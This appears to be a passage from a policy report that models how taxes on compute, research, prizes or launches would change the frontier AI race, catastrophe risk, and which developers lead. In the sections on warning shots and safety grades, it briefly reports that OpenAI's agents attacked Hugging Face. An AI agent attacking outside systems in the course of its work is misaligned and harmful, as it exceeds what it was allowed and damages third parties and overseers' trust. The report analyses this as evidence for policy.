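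This rough inference overstates how much a compute tax would reduce computing. Some of Nvidia's lost customers would buy AMD's chips or design their own, as Google does. A tax on all computing would also apply to those alternatives, so total computing would fall by less than 12%. Nvidia may also charge less than it could to keep its customers loyal, in which case those customers care less about price than its margin suggests.

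The most direct evidence comes from other industries, where governments have changed the after-tax cost of research many times. In a 2002 study of nine rich countries between 1979 and 1997, Nicholas Bloom, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen found that a 10% fall in the cost of research raises research spending by just over 1% at first and by just under 10% in the long run. The long-run figure is close to the lottery's, where total spending including the tax stays constant, so doubling the cost halves research. The short-run figure implies that doubling the cost would cut research by less than a tenth.

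The race may last 18 months, so the short run could be most of what matters. A tax on AI research introduced when the race was already fierce might therefore do much less than the kiln examples suggest. The same tax introduced several years earlier could change how many data centres companies plan.

Several things make these estimates hard to carry over to frontier AI:

- They mostly measure tax breaks worth a few per cent of the cost of research, and a tax meant to slow AI would be many times larger.
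- Smaller firms seem to respond more. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found large effects from British tax relief, and put this down partly to the firms being short of finance. OpenAI is not small, but it is short of finance in a way that Google isn't.
- They measure spending, which isn't the same as research. Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that much of the American government's research money goes into higher pay for scientists, because there are only so many of them. A tax could do the reverse and cut AI researchers' enormous salaries while they kept working at much the same speed.

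The firms in these studies also wanted profit, as far as anyone knows. But if developers' other motives add to the prize without changing how they weigh costs, as honour does in the kiln contest, their response to a tax on research should be about the same. The studies provide much less evidence about the response to a tax on winnings.

### When moving first is rational despite the danger

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, David Tan explained why a catastrophe that everybody shares may deter nobody. His equations also show what a tax could change. Two players can each launch a general AI. The one that launches first, the leader, expects

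(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower expects

SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers to lead when V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), where V is the AI's value if it is safe, π is the probability that it is safe, S is the follower's share of that value, and I is the cost of launching. The loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe, D, cancels out of this threshold because a player suffers it whether it leads or follows.

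Suppose V is $500 billion, π is 80%, D is $2 trillion, I is $100 billion and the follower gets nothing. The leader expects to lose $100 billion and the follower $400 billion, so each wants to go first, even though neither would lose anything if neither launched.

With these numbers, a player prefers to lead once the AI is worth $125 billion. Launching has a positive expected value for the leader only above $625 billion, and for the two players together only above $1,125 billion. Tan calls the range between the first two figures the suicide region. A larger D widens this region because it raises the second figure but not the first.

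All of this assumes that the rival will launch if you don't. If each could trust the other to wait, waiting would be worth zero and launching would be worth minus $100 billion. Tan cites a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can hold when the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their study describes the choice before the race, while his describes players already in it. That seems to describe the models correctly, but whether AI developers can still trust each other is an empirical question, and the letter suggests that many of their employees think they can.

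A tax can change the threshold through I but not through D. In the example, a charge of $800 billion, due at launch, would raise the threshold from $125 billion to $1,125 billion, the level at which launching is worth it for both players together. A compute tax paid during training would not affect the decision to launch, because the developer has already paid it by then. It could only affect how soon the developer reaches that decision, which the model leaves out.

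The government could instead take a share of the winner's gains, but the share would have to be 89%. Paying the loser 44% of the value would do the same job. Sharing needs only half the rate because it makes winning worth less and losing worth more, whereas a tax that the state keeps does only the first. Tan proposes windfall clauses for this purpose. (The figures here follow from his equations but are not his.)

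Tan also proposes liability, which would require the leader to put up collateral before launch. In his equations, the right amount is 2D, the combined loss of the two players, which is $4 trillion in the example. He accepts that no company could post that much when D is the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller sums would still help. In his equations, the leader loses the collateral only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, but in his text, the leader loses it for any launch without independent safety certification. The second version is more practical because the collateral could be collected before a catastrophe. It could also be smaller, because a guaranteed charge of $800 billion deters as much as a one-in-five chance of losing $4 trillion.

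The model also covers the mission motive. Suppose each player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Letting the rival go first then looks $200 billion worse, and Tan calls this extra reason to lead the saviour premium. Here the premium exceeds the cost of launching, so each player would launch even a worthless AI to stop the other from launching one it considers less safe. Even a 100% tax on the winner's gains could not prevent this. A charge at launch could, but it would have to be $1 trillion instead of $800 billion.

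The premium grows with D, so the players who fear disaster most have the strongest reason to go first. Tan therefore predicts that a limited disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led to new rules, and might speed it up. The Hugging Face attack is a small test of this prediction, which has not held up well so far. OpenAI paused some training runs, and rival chief executives backed a slower pace within two months. But Tan's model is about launching an AI that could end the race, and pausing training runs is a much easier sacrifice when nobody is close to launching one.

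Tan's players are states, and he has the United States and China in mind. No higher authority could charge either of them $800 billion for a launch. A government can tax its own developers, but if it believes that the winner in AI will win overall, it is also the funder most likely to refill their budgets.

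## Whether a tax shifts frontier work to less cautious developers

Most of the taxes discussed so far apply equally to every developer. A real tax would probably miss some developers, and those might be the least careful. Total risk can therefore change with who does the work as well as with how much is done. The change due to who does the work is called the composition effect, and it can cancel some or all of the benefit of slowing developers down.

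A tax can move frontier work towards careless developers in three ways:

- Some developers escape the tax, because they are abroad or because they don't do the thing it counts. A token tax, for instance, collects nothing when people download a model and run it on their own machines.
- Some developers owe the tax but don't respond to it, because their funders cover the bill.
- Rivals react when a taxed developer slows down, and they may speed up.

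### One careful kiln owner and one careless one

Suppose two kiln owners compete in a lottery contest for a patent worth $100 million and have the same research costs. Each does $25 million of research. The careful owner's experimental kilns burn down one house for every $1 million of research and the careless owner's burn down four, so together they burn down 125 houses.

The town now taxes research at 50%, but only the careful owner lives within its borders. The careful owner cuts research to $16 million. The careless owner also cuts his, from $25 million to $24 million, because the race is less close. If he kept spending $25 million, his last dollar would add only about 95 cents to his expected winnings.

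Total research falls by a fifth, from $50 million to $40 million. If the owners still did equal shares, the number of houses burned would also fall by a fifth, to 100. But the careless owner now does 60% of the research, so each million dollars spent burns down an average of 2.8 houses instead of 2.5, and the town loses 112 houses. The tax saves 25 houses by reducing research but loses 12 through the composition effect, so it still saves 13 on balance.

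The tax does only harm if all the danger comes from the winner's kiln. Suppose the experiments are harmless, but the winning kiln will be built all over the country, and the careless owner's version is four times as dangerous as the careful owner's. The tax raises the careless owner's share of the research, and with it his chance of winning, from 50% to 60%. If the careful owner's kiln has a danger of 1, the expected danger rises from 2.5 to 2.8.

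The same tax on the same two owners therefore cuts harm by about 10% if harm depends on everyone's effort, but raises it by 12% if harm depends on who wins. If harm depends on both, the tax increases it when the winner accounts for more than about 46% of the harm.

Frontier AI poses both kinds of danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any developer had won the race, and every developer's work makes accidents like that more likely. The danger from the first AI to surpass human scientists depends much more on who builds it and how carefully. People who worry mainly about that moment therefore have more reason to worry about the composition effect than people who worry about a series of accidents along the way.

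A tax that covers both owners can have the same effect if they respond differently. The table compares several cases.

| Tax | Careful owner's research | Careless owner's research | Houses burned, if harm follows effort | Expected danger, if it depends on the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million | $25 million | 125 | 2.5 |
| 50% on the careful owner's research | $16 million | $24 million | 112 | 2.8 |
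| 50% on both owners' research | $16.7 million | $16.7 million | 83 | 2.5 |
| 50% on both, but funders cover the careless owner's tax | $15.8 million | $25 million | 116 | 2.8 |
| Half the money prize, when half of what the careless owner wants is honour | $12 million | $18 million | 84 | 2.8 |

A uniform tax doesn't shift research toward the careless owner when both owners respond to it in the same way. If the careless owner's funders keep him doing $25 million of research, the uniform tax does slightly worse than a tax he escapes altogether. A tax on the prize cuts research a great deal, but it still gives the careless owner a 60% chance of winning, because he also wants something the town can't tax.

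The result in the last row would reverse if the careful owner were the one with motives other than profit. A developer whose mission is safety might keep racing under a tax on the prize while its profit-seeking rivals slowed down. Whether such motives worsen the composition effect therefore depends on which developers have them.

### When the careful developer is ahead

The careless owner slowed down because the two started level. If research instead costs the careful owner half as much, he leads with $44 million of research to the careless owner's $22 million. A 50% tax on the careful owner alone then cuts his research to $33 million, and the careless owner raises his to $24 million because he has a better chance of catching up.

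The tax cuts the leader's research by a quarter, but the number of houses burned still falls only from 133 to 131. If the careless owner's experiments burned down eight houses per $1 million instead of four, the tax would raise the number from 222 to 229. The tax increases total harm whenever the careless owner's research is more than about 5.2 times as dangerous as the leader's. In a level race the tax can't increase total harm, because both owners slow down.

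So a one-sided tax is most likely to backfire when it falls on a leader that is also by far the most careful developer. Anthropic arguably fits that description, since it was ahead in the race when Amodei called for a slowdown and, as discussed below, it tops the best-known safety ranking.

### Charging developers different prices for compute

In the kiln example, each owner's level of care is fixed. Real developers choose how much to spend on safety, and that choice depends on how the race is going. In Jensen and colleagues' model of safety and performance, this can reverse the conclusion.

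Jensen and colleagues ask which of two developers a government should help with cheaper compute. Their analysis also applies to taxes, because giving one developer a discount results in the same two prices as starting both at the lower price and adding a surcharge for the other. So if it is safer to give the discount to the careless developer, it is safer to put the surcharge on the careful one.

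They define the more cautious developer as either the one that thinks a disaster would cost it more or the one that thinks safety is harder to achieve. Under the first definition, they find that subsidizing the less cautious developer is safer for many parameter values. In one example, where a disaster would cost one developer twice as much as the other, subsidizing the less cautious developer is safer however strong the trade-off between safety and performance is. In another, where safety compute is ten times as productive and performance compute half as productive, subsidizing the more cautious developer is safer if the trade-off is strong enough.

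The earlier two-developer example shows how this happens. Take the version in which θ is 1.5, where dearer compute for everybody makes a disaster less likely. One developer loses only the prize in a disaster, as before. The other also suffers a further loss as large as the prize, so it takes more care. The government can double the price of compute for either or both. (These figures are not in the paper.)

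| Who pays double for compute | Chance that the careful developer causes a disaster | Chance that the other does | Chance of any disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.0% | 9.6% | 15.0% |
| The careful developer | 5.5% | 8.9% | 14.0% |
| The other developer | 5.8% | 9.4% | 14.7% |
| Both | 5.5% | 8.9% | 13.9% |

Taxing only the careful developer is safer than taxing only the careless one, and almost as safe as taxing both. When only the careful developer is taxed, the careless developer's chance of winning rises from 54% to 61%. It then has more to lose from a disaster and less need to sacrifice safety, so it becomes more careful. Taxing only the careless developer puts it under pressure, and it protects its performance at the expense of safety.

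The differences in the table are all small, and they depend on the careless developer relaxing once it is ahead. They may not hold for a developer that neglects safety because it thinks the danger is imaginary, a case Jensen and colleagues cover with their second definition of caution. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is far easier than the other does, it is safer to help the one that thinks it is hard. When the two disagree only moderately, helping the more cautious one can make a disaster more likely. When every developer can cause a disaster, Jensen and colleagues find no such rule, even for large disagreements.

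They find that as one developer's compute becomes almost free, the chance of a disaster falls towards zero, provided that developers also lose something beyond the prize in a disaster. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that its rival can't compete, so it can spend its cheap compute on safety. But for moderate and strong trade-offs, a small discount for one developer makes a disaster more likely, and only a large one makes it less likely. The near-zero result also assumes that being first is worth the same however advanced the AI is. If developers want better AI for its own sake, even one with no serious rival would keep pushing performance.

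To use this result, a government would have to choose a single winner, and choose it well. Taxing the developer that seems most responsible modestly less than the others could easily do harm. Basing each developer's tax rate on the danger of its work rather than its reputation would avoid part of this problem, because a developer could lower its rate by becoming safer.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

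When a lab slows down alone, because of a tax or its own promise, its rivals can still choose their own pace. Gan works out what happens in the three-lab model described earlier, where racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

If one lab cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the share that would be best under a common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, compared with 6% if all three followed the rule, so one lab's restraint achieves 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar share. The last column of the table uses Gan's formulas but is not in the paper.

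| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three labs did the same | Restrained lab's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

The rivals' response has only a modest effect. If they had kept their research at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61%, because the restrained lab stopped producing most of its third of the hazard. Their response lowers the chance by another four points.

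Gan's labs are equally dangerous, so the table can't show the effect of work shifting to less cautious labs. Suppose instead that the restrained lab is more careful, producing only a ninth of the hazard at full speed, while each rival produces four-ninths. If the rivals still slowed to 35%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 67%. The restrained lab would also have given up nearly all its chance of winning. That would matter a great deal if the winner's caution affected what happened after the race, which Gan's model leaves out.

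Whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the prize. Gan finds that when one of N equal labs slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of a losing lab, and speed up if it is less. With two labs, the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. With three, it is 3, the ratio in Gan's main case, so a small slowdown has no first-order effect on the others. With four, it is 8, so if losing labs are worth $500 billion each, as in the earlier example, the others slow only if the prize is above $4 trillion.

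The same was true in the level kiln race, where the careless owner barely reacted to a 50% tax on his rival. The common claim that rivals will fill the gap is therefore too strong in both models. But even if rivals only hold their pace, one-sided restraint is disappointing.

### An experiment on falling behind

People may not react as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the July 2026 study that supplied the payoffs for the earlier fine calculation, observed how people behaved in a small race.

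Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online through Prolific, and 340 finished. Each played a company racing one other company. In every round, both players chose either safe work, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe work, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but a winner who had chosen unsafe work might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe work, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

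The results didn't match the study's registered predictions. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations), and players' general attitude to risk, measured in a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices. After the first round, players chose unsafe work 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players, and the clearest was imitation. Controlling for the players' positions in the race, the odds of choosing unsafe work were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. For example, a player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe work after a safe move by the opponent would have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one.

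Falling behind had a smaller effect. In the fullest model, when both players had chosen safe work in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of unsafe work by about 34%, enough to turn an even chance into about 57%. Among players who had just chosen unsafe work, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. The main estimate becomes statistically insignificant when the model leaves out the player's first-round choice, and a simpler model without interactions suggests that being ahead goes with slightly more unsafe work. The researchers did this analysis after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn that it doesn't show cause and effect.

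So the experiment offers weak evidence that a tax would make a careful developer careless by putting it behind, but better evidence for imitation. If an untaxed rival cuts corners, taxed developers may do the same. The composition effect would then understate the harm, because it assumes that each developer's caution stays the same.

It is doubtful how far these results apply to firms. The players risked only their own small winnings and couldn't harm anyone else. They played for a few minutes against one rival and answered to nobody, while a developer has a board, regulators, staff who can resign and a reputation. The level of competition was also the same in every group, so the experiment can't show that more competition makes people less safe. It does show that unsafe work can be common even when the players themselves bear the loss from a failure. Players facing a maximum risk of 90%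 still chose unsafe work more than half the time.

### Which developers are less cautious

The risk weights of 1 and 4 in the kiln example are invented, and nobody has real ones for AI developers. The nearest thing is the school-style safety grades that a panel of experts gives companies twice a year for the Future of Life Institute. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and it funded one of the race experiment's researchers. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for preventing an existential catastrophe.

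| Company | Home | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | China | between Meta's grade and a fail |
| xAI | United States | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F |
| Mistral | France | F |

Anthropic scored 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28 on a safety index where an A+ is worth 4.3, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports scores of 0.65 for xAI and 0.47 for DeepSeek.

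An American tax would reach the four companies with the best safety grades from the Future of Life Institute and miss four of the five with the worst. This should worry a government, because every untaxed company ranks below Meta. But xAI, which failed, would also pay the tax, and the institute stresses that inadequate safety is a global problem, with one failing company each in the United States, China and Europe.

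The ranking also changes quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) found the same gap between the top three and the rest, but over the next seven months Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

There are good reasons not to read the grades as risk weights:

- They measure policies and openness more than results. eWEEK notes that they don't certify how safely any model performs.
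- Silence probably costs marks. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and all four rank sixth or lower.
- Some of the criteria are matters of judgement. The reviewers count the industry's turn to military work as a harm, which a defence ministry would presumably not.
- The grades of the leaders may be falling in substance. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports.

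*AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), a Korean newspaper article, reports that the institute fears this retreat will press other companies to lower their standards too. That would repeat the imitation from the race experiment on a larger scale. The gap in caution between taxed and untaxed companies could then shrink because the more cautious companies had lowered their standards.

Most importantly, the grades don't measure how powerful a company's models are. A careless developer with a weak model may be less dangerous than a careful developer with a strong one. Anthropic came first in the index, but NDTV reports that in April 2026 it released its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organizations, because the model could expose security flaws to attackers. OpenAI came second, and its agents attacked Hugging Face. If danger grows steeply with capability, the best-graded companies could have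 the highest risk weights, and a tax that fell mainly on them would have a favourable composition effect.

So the size of the lag matters as well as the grades. Mistral and the three Chinese companies all publish open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify. Mistral told the AFP news agency that the index doesn't suit this approach. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. With a lag that short, the untaxed companies could replace the leaders soon after the leaders slowed down. But the estimate is more than a year old, and a benchmark average can hide much larger gaps in the abilities that matter most for safety.

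Companies a few months behind the leaders may be there partly because they build on the leaders' work. They can train on a better model's answers, hire people who worked on it, and skip approaches that failed for others. To the extent that a laggard depends on the leaders' progress, a tax that slows the leaders also slows the laggard. Amodei's concession that being ahead speeds up the whole field supports this. A laggard with its own chips and ideas would instead catch up with the leaders and overtake them.

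### Whether restraint hands the lead to rivals

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often argue that slowing American developers at all helps China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". The next month, OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters said that the country would otherwise lose the AI race.

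In terms of the kiln example, the foreign rival has a very high risk weight under this argument, and the danger depends on who wins. If both are true, a one-sided tax does harm, as the town's tax did. The argument doesn't depend on Chinese developers having more accidents, because the feared harm is what the Chinese government would do with a lead.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the policy that follows from it the Regulation Sacrifice, and argues that the policy fails even if only national security counts. He thinks it depends on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation a lot, and that moving faster makes a country safer.

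Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. These figures, from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, reflect which answers users preferred, so they are a loose guide to who would first build an AI that could do research by itself. America would give up little by losing a two-month lead, since in Gan's model a two-month head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by only about 16%. But a rival two months behind also needs little time to get in front, and every further two months of delay would lower a lab's odds by about as much again. A tax that delayed American labs by a year would therefore hurt their chances far more than losing their present lead.

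His reply on innovation is that good rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. He cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. This is somewhat reassuring about audits and reporting duties, but it doesn't carry over well to a corrective tax on speed, which is meant to slow developers. A tax that costs them little will move little work to their rivals, but it will also do little to correct the race. Evidence about mild environmental rules can't show what would happen under a tax large enough to halve developers' research.

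Abiri's case against the third assumption is stronger. He argues that the main dangers, including cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons and AI that nobody controls, would hurt a country even if its own companies were ahead. A dangerous model can leak, and pathogens can cross borders. If he is right, most of the harm depends on everyone's effort, and a tax that slows one side is worth having as long as the other side doesn't speed up much. In the level kiln race, the one-sided tax reduced this kind of harm by 10% even though the untaxed owner was four times as dangerous. The reduction would have been 20% if the two had been equally dangerous.

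The disagreement is therefore mostly about the kind of danger, and only partly about whether China would overtake America. People who expect a decisive AI, whose owner can dictate to everyone else, will care who wins and reject a one-sided tax, perhaps even at a low rate. Those who expect accidents and misuse from many developers can accept some loss of position. Abiri's article is about regulation in general and doesn't estimate how much of the danger comes from each.

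Governments could reduce the shift abroad by charging foreign AI services at the border, like the import charge in the cement study, or by agreeing on a common tax rate. Neither measure would apply to a state that built AI for its own use and refused to join the agreement.

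## Taxes that keep new firms out, and whether fewer developers are safer

A tax can change how many developers there are as well as how they share the work. In several models of the AI race, the race is safer with fewer developers. If those models are right, a tax that keeps firms out has a safety benefit. Opponents of AI taxes overlook this benefit and usually count the loss of a competitor as a harm.

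### When a tax is a barrier to entry

Suppose the town has two kilns. The large one makes a pallet for $20 and the small one for $48. Demand is the same as before, and each owner chooses how much to produce, taking the other's output as given. The table compares three taxes that would cut the smoke.

| Tax | Price | Large kiln's sales | Small kiln's sales | Large kiln's daily profit | Small kiln's daily profit |
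|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $56 | 36 | 8 | $1,296 | $64 |
| $70 a day for each kiln | $60 | 40 | 0 | $1,530 | closed |
| $12 on every pallet | $64 | 32 | 4 | $1,024 | $16 |
| $12 on each pallet a kiln sells beyond 20 | $60 | 28 | 12 | $1,024 | $144 |

The daily fee costs the large kiln less than $2 a pallet and the small one almost $9. The small kiln closes, and the large one can then charge the monopoly price. It earns $234 a day more than before, even after paying the fee, so its owner would gladly campaign for the tax.

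The tax on every pallet also hurts the small kiln badly, but the kiln stays open until the rate reaches $24, and the large kiln loses money at every tax rate. With the first 20 pallets exempt, the small kiln benefits instead, because it pays no tax and gains customers as its rival's costs rise. The fee and the tax with the exemption both reduce sales from 44 pallets to 40, so they remove the same amount of smoke, but the fee leaves the town with a monopoly, while the tax with the exemption makes the small kiln a stronger competitor.

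Like the fee, the cost of complying with a tax or a rule can fall hardest on small firms. An audit that cost $50 million a year would take about 0.06% of Anthropic's annualised revenue but half the revenue of a startup with $100 million in sales. Senator Sanders's threshold of $200 million in annual gross receipts would spare that startup, but a threshold also gives firms just below it a reason to stop growing.

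At the frontier, a $50 million audit is unlikely to keep anyone out, because a newcomer needs billions for compute anyway. A new tax on training could matter more, because it would not apply to models already trained. A newcomer that needed $5 billion of compute to match an existing model would pay $10 billion in total under a 100% tax, while the existing model's owner paid no tax to train it. That advantage lasts only until the established firm's next big training run, which in the current race might be a few months away.

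Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Responding to similar criticism in August 2026, Amodei said that whether regulation leads to capture by the industry "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies down (Fortune 2026). The brick town example supports his first point. Readers can check the second by looking at whether a proposal charges per unit or per firm and whether it exempts small firms. The effect of Representative Jayapal's licensing plan on competition would depend heavily on whether its fees grew with company size.

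### Two teams against five

The claim that fewer developers are safer goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in a journal in 2016. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

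A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. At e = 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. The higher µ is, the more talent decides the race and the less a team can gain by skimping on safety.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d gains and loses as follows:

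- Its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing.
- Its chance of causing a disaster rises by d in the cases where it would have won anyway, and it wins one time in n.

The team stops cutting when se/µ = 1/n, so its safety level is

s = µ/(en)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 50% and five teams choose 20%. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The benefit of cutting a corner is the same in both races, but a team in a crowd seldom wins and so seldom pays for its own carelessness.

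Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the case where each team knows its own capability and the case where all capabilities are public. The table applies the formulas at e = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

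More teams can be safer when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Strong teams then take full precautions and only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of capability (µ) at 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. But adding teams reduces the risk only where the danger is already small. With e still at 0.5, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 3.8, where the risk is roughly 5% either way.

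Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and reducing the enmity between them. In their model, with five teams, µ = 1 and no team knowing any team's capability, including its own, halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%. Reducing the number of teams from five to two lowers it more. A tax on the winner reduces enmity only if losing is worth something. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a team values only winning without a disaster, so a tax on the winner's gains doesn't change its choice of safety.

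The model doesn't include money, so it can't show what happens to the resources of a team that leaves. It also lets each team choose its safety level only once. It is best read as a simple explanation of why crowding might be dangerous.

### When firms divide a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe but delays AGI. If more firms split the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

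The paper's critical market size is the number of firms above which each firm expects to lose, rather than gain, when somebody reaches AGI. In a larger market, firms still race because staying out would not protect them from a catastrophe.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical size, and more dangerous when the number is above it. A compute tax takes resources away, so with few firms it should make AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

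A small example, which is not from the paper but gives the same pattern, shows why the sign changes. Several kiln owners race to develop a new brick, and each divides his workers between speed and care. The chance that the winner's brick causes a disaster equals the share of his workers he put on speed. A disaster costs every owner as much as the prize is worth, and the losers otherwise get nothing. If every worker in town worked on speed, somebody would succeed after a year on average. The owners discount the future at 5% a year. The table shows the results with all the workers and after a tax that halves every owner's workforce.

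| Owners | Chance of disaster | Average wait | Chance of disaster after the tax | Average wait after the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 8.6 years | 14.5% | 13.8 years |
| 2 | 21.4% | 4.7 years | 22.1% | 9.0 years |
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 years | 25% | 8.0 years |
| 5 | 27.8% | 3.6 years | 27.3% | 7.3 years |
| 10 | 29.9% | 3.3 years | 29.1% | 6.9 years |

The critical number of owners in this example is three. At that number, each owner has a 25% chance of winning safely and a 25% chance of suffering a disaster, and the expected gain and loss cancel. The race is worth running with two owners but not with five.

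An owner deciding how much to hurry compares winning now with letting the race go on. The tax delays the end of the race, so owners give that end less weight today. Owners who expect the race to end well for them then find waiting less attractive and hurry more, while those who expect it to end badly find waiting less frightening and take more care.

The harm from the tax is small in this example. With two owners, the tax adds 0.7 percentage points to the chance of disaster and nearly doubles the wait. Someone who thinks that time itself makes AI safer, as it does in Gan's main case, would accept the added risk for the longer wait. The tax does clear damage only when there is one owner, which is also when a tax on racing is least needed.

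It is also unclear whether the number of frontier AI developers is above or below the critical number. In the example, the critical number is two plus the prize divided by an owner's loss in a disaster. If developers see that loss as larger than the prize, the critical number is below three, and a compute tax on three or more developers lowers the risk. If the loss is only a tenth of the prize, the critical number is 12, and the same tax raises the risk when there are fewer than 12 developers. Whether the tax helps therefore depends on how much developers think they would lose, and their public statements are a poor guide to that.

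According to the Harris School of Public Policy's account, Dziuda concludes that taxing or restricting resources isn't always the answer. She suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have room for both safety and capability. In the brick example, nearly all of the reduction in risk comes from limiting competitors. Merging five owners into two, while keeping all their workers, cuts the chance of disaster from 27.8% to 21.4%, and then doubling the workforce cuts it only to 20.8%.

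Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also find that a cautious public developer can improve matters in some circumstances, because private rivals respond by taking more care. The public developer joins the race as an extra competitor, so even in this model the number of developers isn't all that matters.

### Two, three and four labs

Gan's model gives the most striking figures in favor of a smaller industry, because each extra lab gives every other lab one more rival to take the prize from.

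Gan models the danger in two ways. In the main version, the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same however many labs there are, so each lab is less dangerous when there are four than when there are three. In the other version, every lab carries a fixed hazard, so a new lab adds to the total. The last two columns of the table are approximate because they are interpolated between Gan's published figures.

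| Labs | Research share, fixed industry hazard | Chance of catastrophe | Research share, fixed hazard per lab | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% | 34% | 55% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 44% | 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | 34% | 87% |

If the industry's hazard is fixed, each lab takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates as the number of labs grows, and research climbs to the 95% limit. If the hazard per lab is fixed instead, that share stays constant. The prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's value as labs multiply, so each lab's incentive to race peaks at three labs and then falls. Total risk still rises because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

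Going from three labs to two cuts the risk by about 20 percentage points in both versions, while going from five to four barely reduces it. On these numbers, driving out one of three labs would reduce the risk nearly as much as the two-thirds tax on the prize, which left the risk at 49%.

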